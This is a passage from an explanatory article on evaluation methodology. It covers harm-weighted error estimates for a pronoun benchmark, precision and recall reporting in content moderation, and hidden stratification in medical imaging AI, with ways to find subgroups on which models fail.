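Weighting results by real frequencies alone treats every error as equally harmful. Weighting errors by harm as well, using *c* from the earlier calculation, corrects for this and also affects how many rare cases to collect. In the 1,000-item example, an even split between ambiguous and ordinary pronouns gives the most precise estimate of total harm if an error on an ambiguous pronoun does about 17 times as much harm as an error on an ordinary one. If both errors do the same harm, the most precise estimate needs only 56 ambiguous items.

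Statistics can't determine the weights. Wei and colleagues discuss who should choose them in content moderation. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report the "accuracy" of their automated systems but doesn't define the term. Removing a lawful post interferes with freedom of expression, while leaving illegal hate speech online fails to protect people from discrimination. A platform already trades one error against the other when it sets the confidence threshold for removing a post.

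They argue that platforms should report precision and recall separately, so that regulators and the public can see the trade-off and challenge it. A single accuracy figure would have hidden how much their own filter missed.

Separate scores for each stratum of a pronoun benchmark would likewise let whoever is responsible for the system's use choose the harm weights. A seller could still choose weights that favor its own product, so buyers should set theirs before they see the scores. They may not need exact values. To choose between Systems A and B, a buyer would only have to decide whether the true value was above the break-even point of 1.23.

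### The stratum nobody defined

All these methods require somebody to name the rare case first. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes a group that its dataset's labels did not record. A program for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays had an AUC of 0.87, meaning it had an 87% chance of ranking a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it.

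A radiologist who looked through the program's mistakes noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain but only 0.77 for untreated patients, whose lives were in danger and who had the most to gain from a diagnosis. In the test data, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain and so were already being treated.

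The researchers compared three ways of finding such groups:

- **Listing subgroups in advance.** Experts label every subgroup they consider important. This showed that a program that found 98% of hip fractures found only 90% of the subtle ones, but it can't reveal a group that the experts didn't think of.
- **Reading the errors.** This is how the radiologist discovered the problem with drains. It depends on somebody noticing the pattern, and very rare groups may produce too few errors to notice.
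- **Automatic clustering.** A program groups cases that look similar to the model, and people examine the groups with many errors. Drains appeared in 17% of one high-error group and 84% of a low-error one, so this could have led to the same discovery. On a set of bone X-rays, it failed to separate the known subgroups.

Subgroup scores are an important requirement for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration, according to *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology*. But researchers can only calculate them if somebody has recorded who belongs to each subgroup, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that the groups on which systems fail don't always match the information developers have. Clustering is also limited. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) explains that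 a network learns during training to ignore differences that seem irrelevant, so the feature that causes the failures may not show up in the clusters.

In a pronoun test, the hidden group might be people who use singular "they", or characters a story never names. The random sample of ordinary pronouns gives researchers some chance of finding such a group, because nobody chose its contents. In the 500/500 design, the system makes about 15 errors on the 500 ordinary items, few enough for one person to read. If such a group made up 1% of ordinary pronouns and the system got all of the group's pronouns wrong, about five of the 15 errors would come from it. A group ten times rarer would probably not appear in the sample at all.

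Five similar errors can be a coincidence, so once researchers have named a suspected group, they should collect new examples of it and test the system on those.
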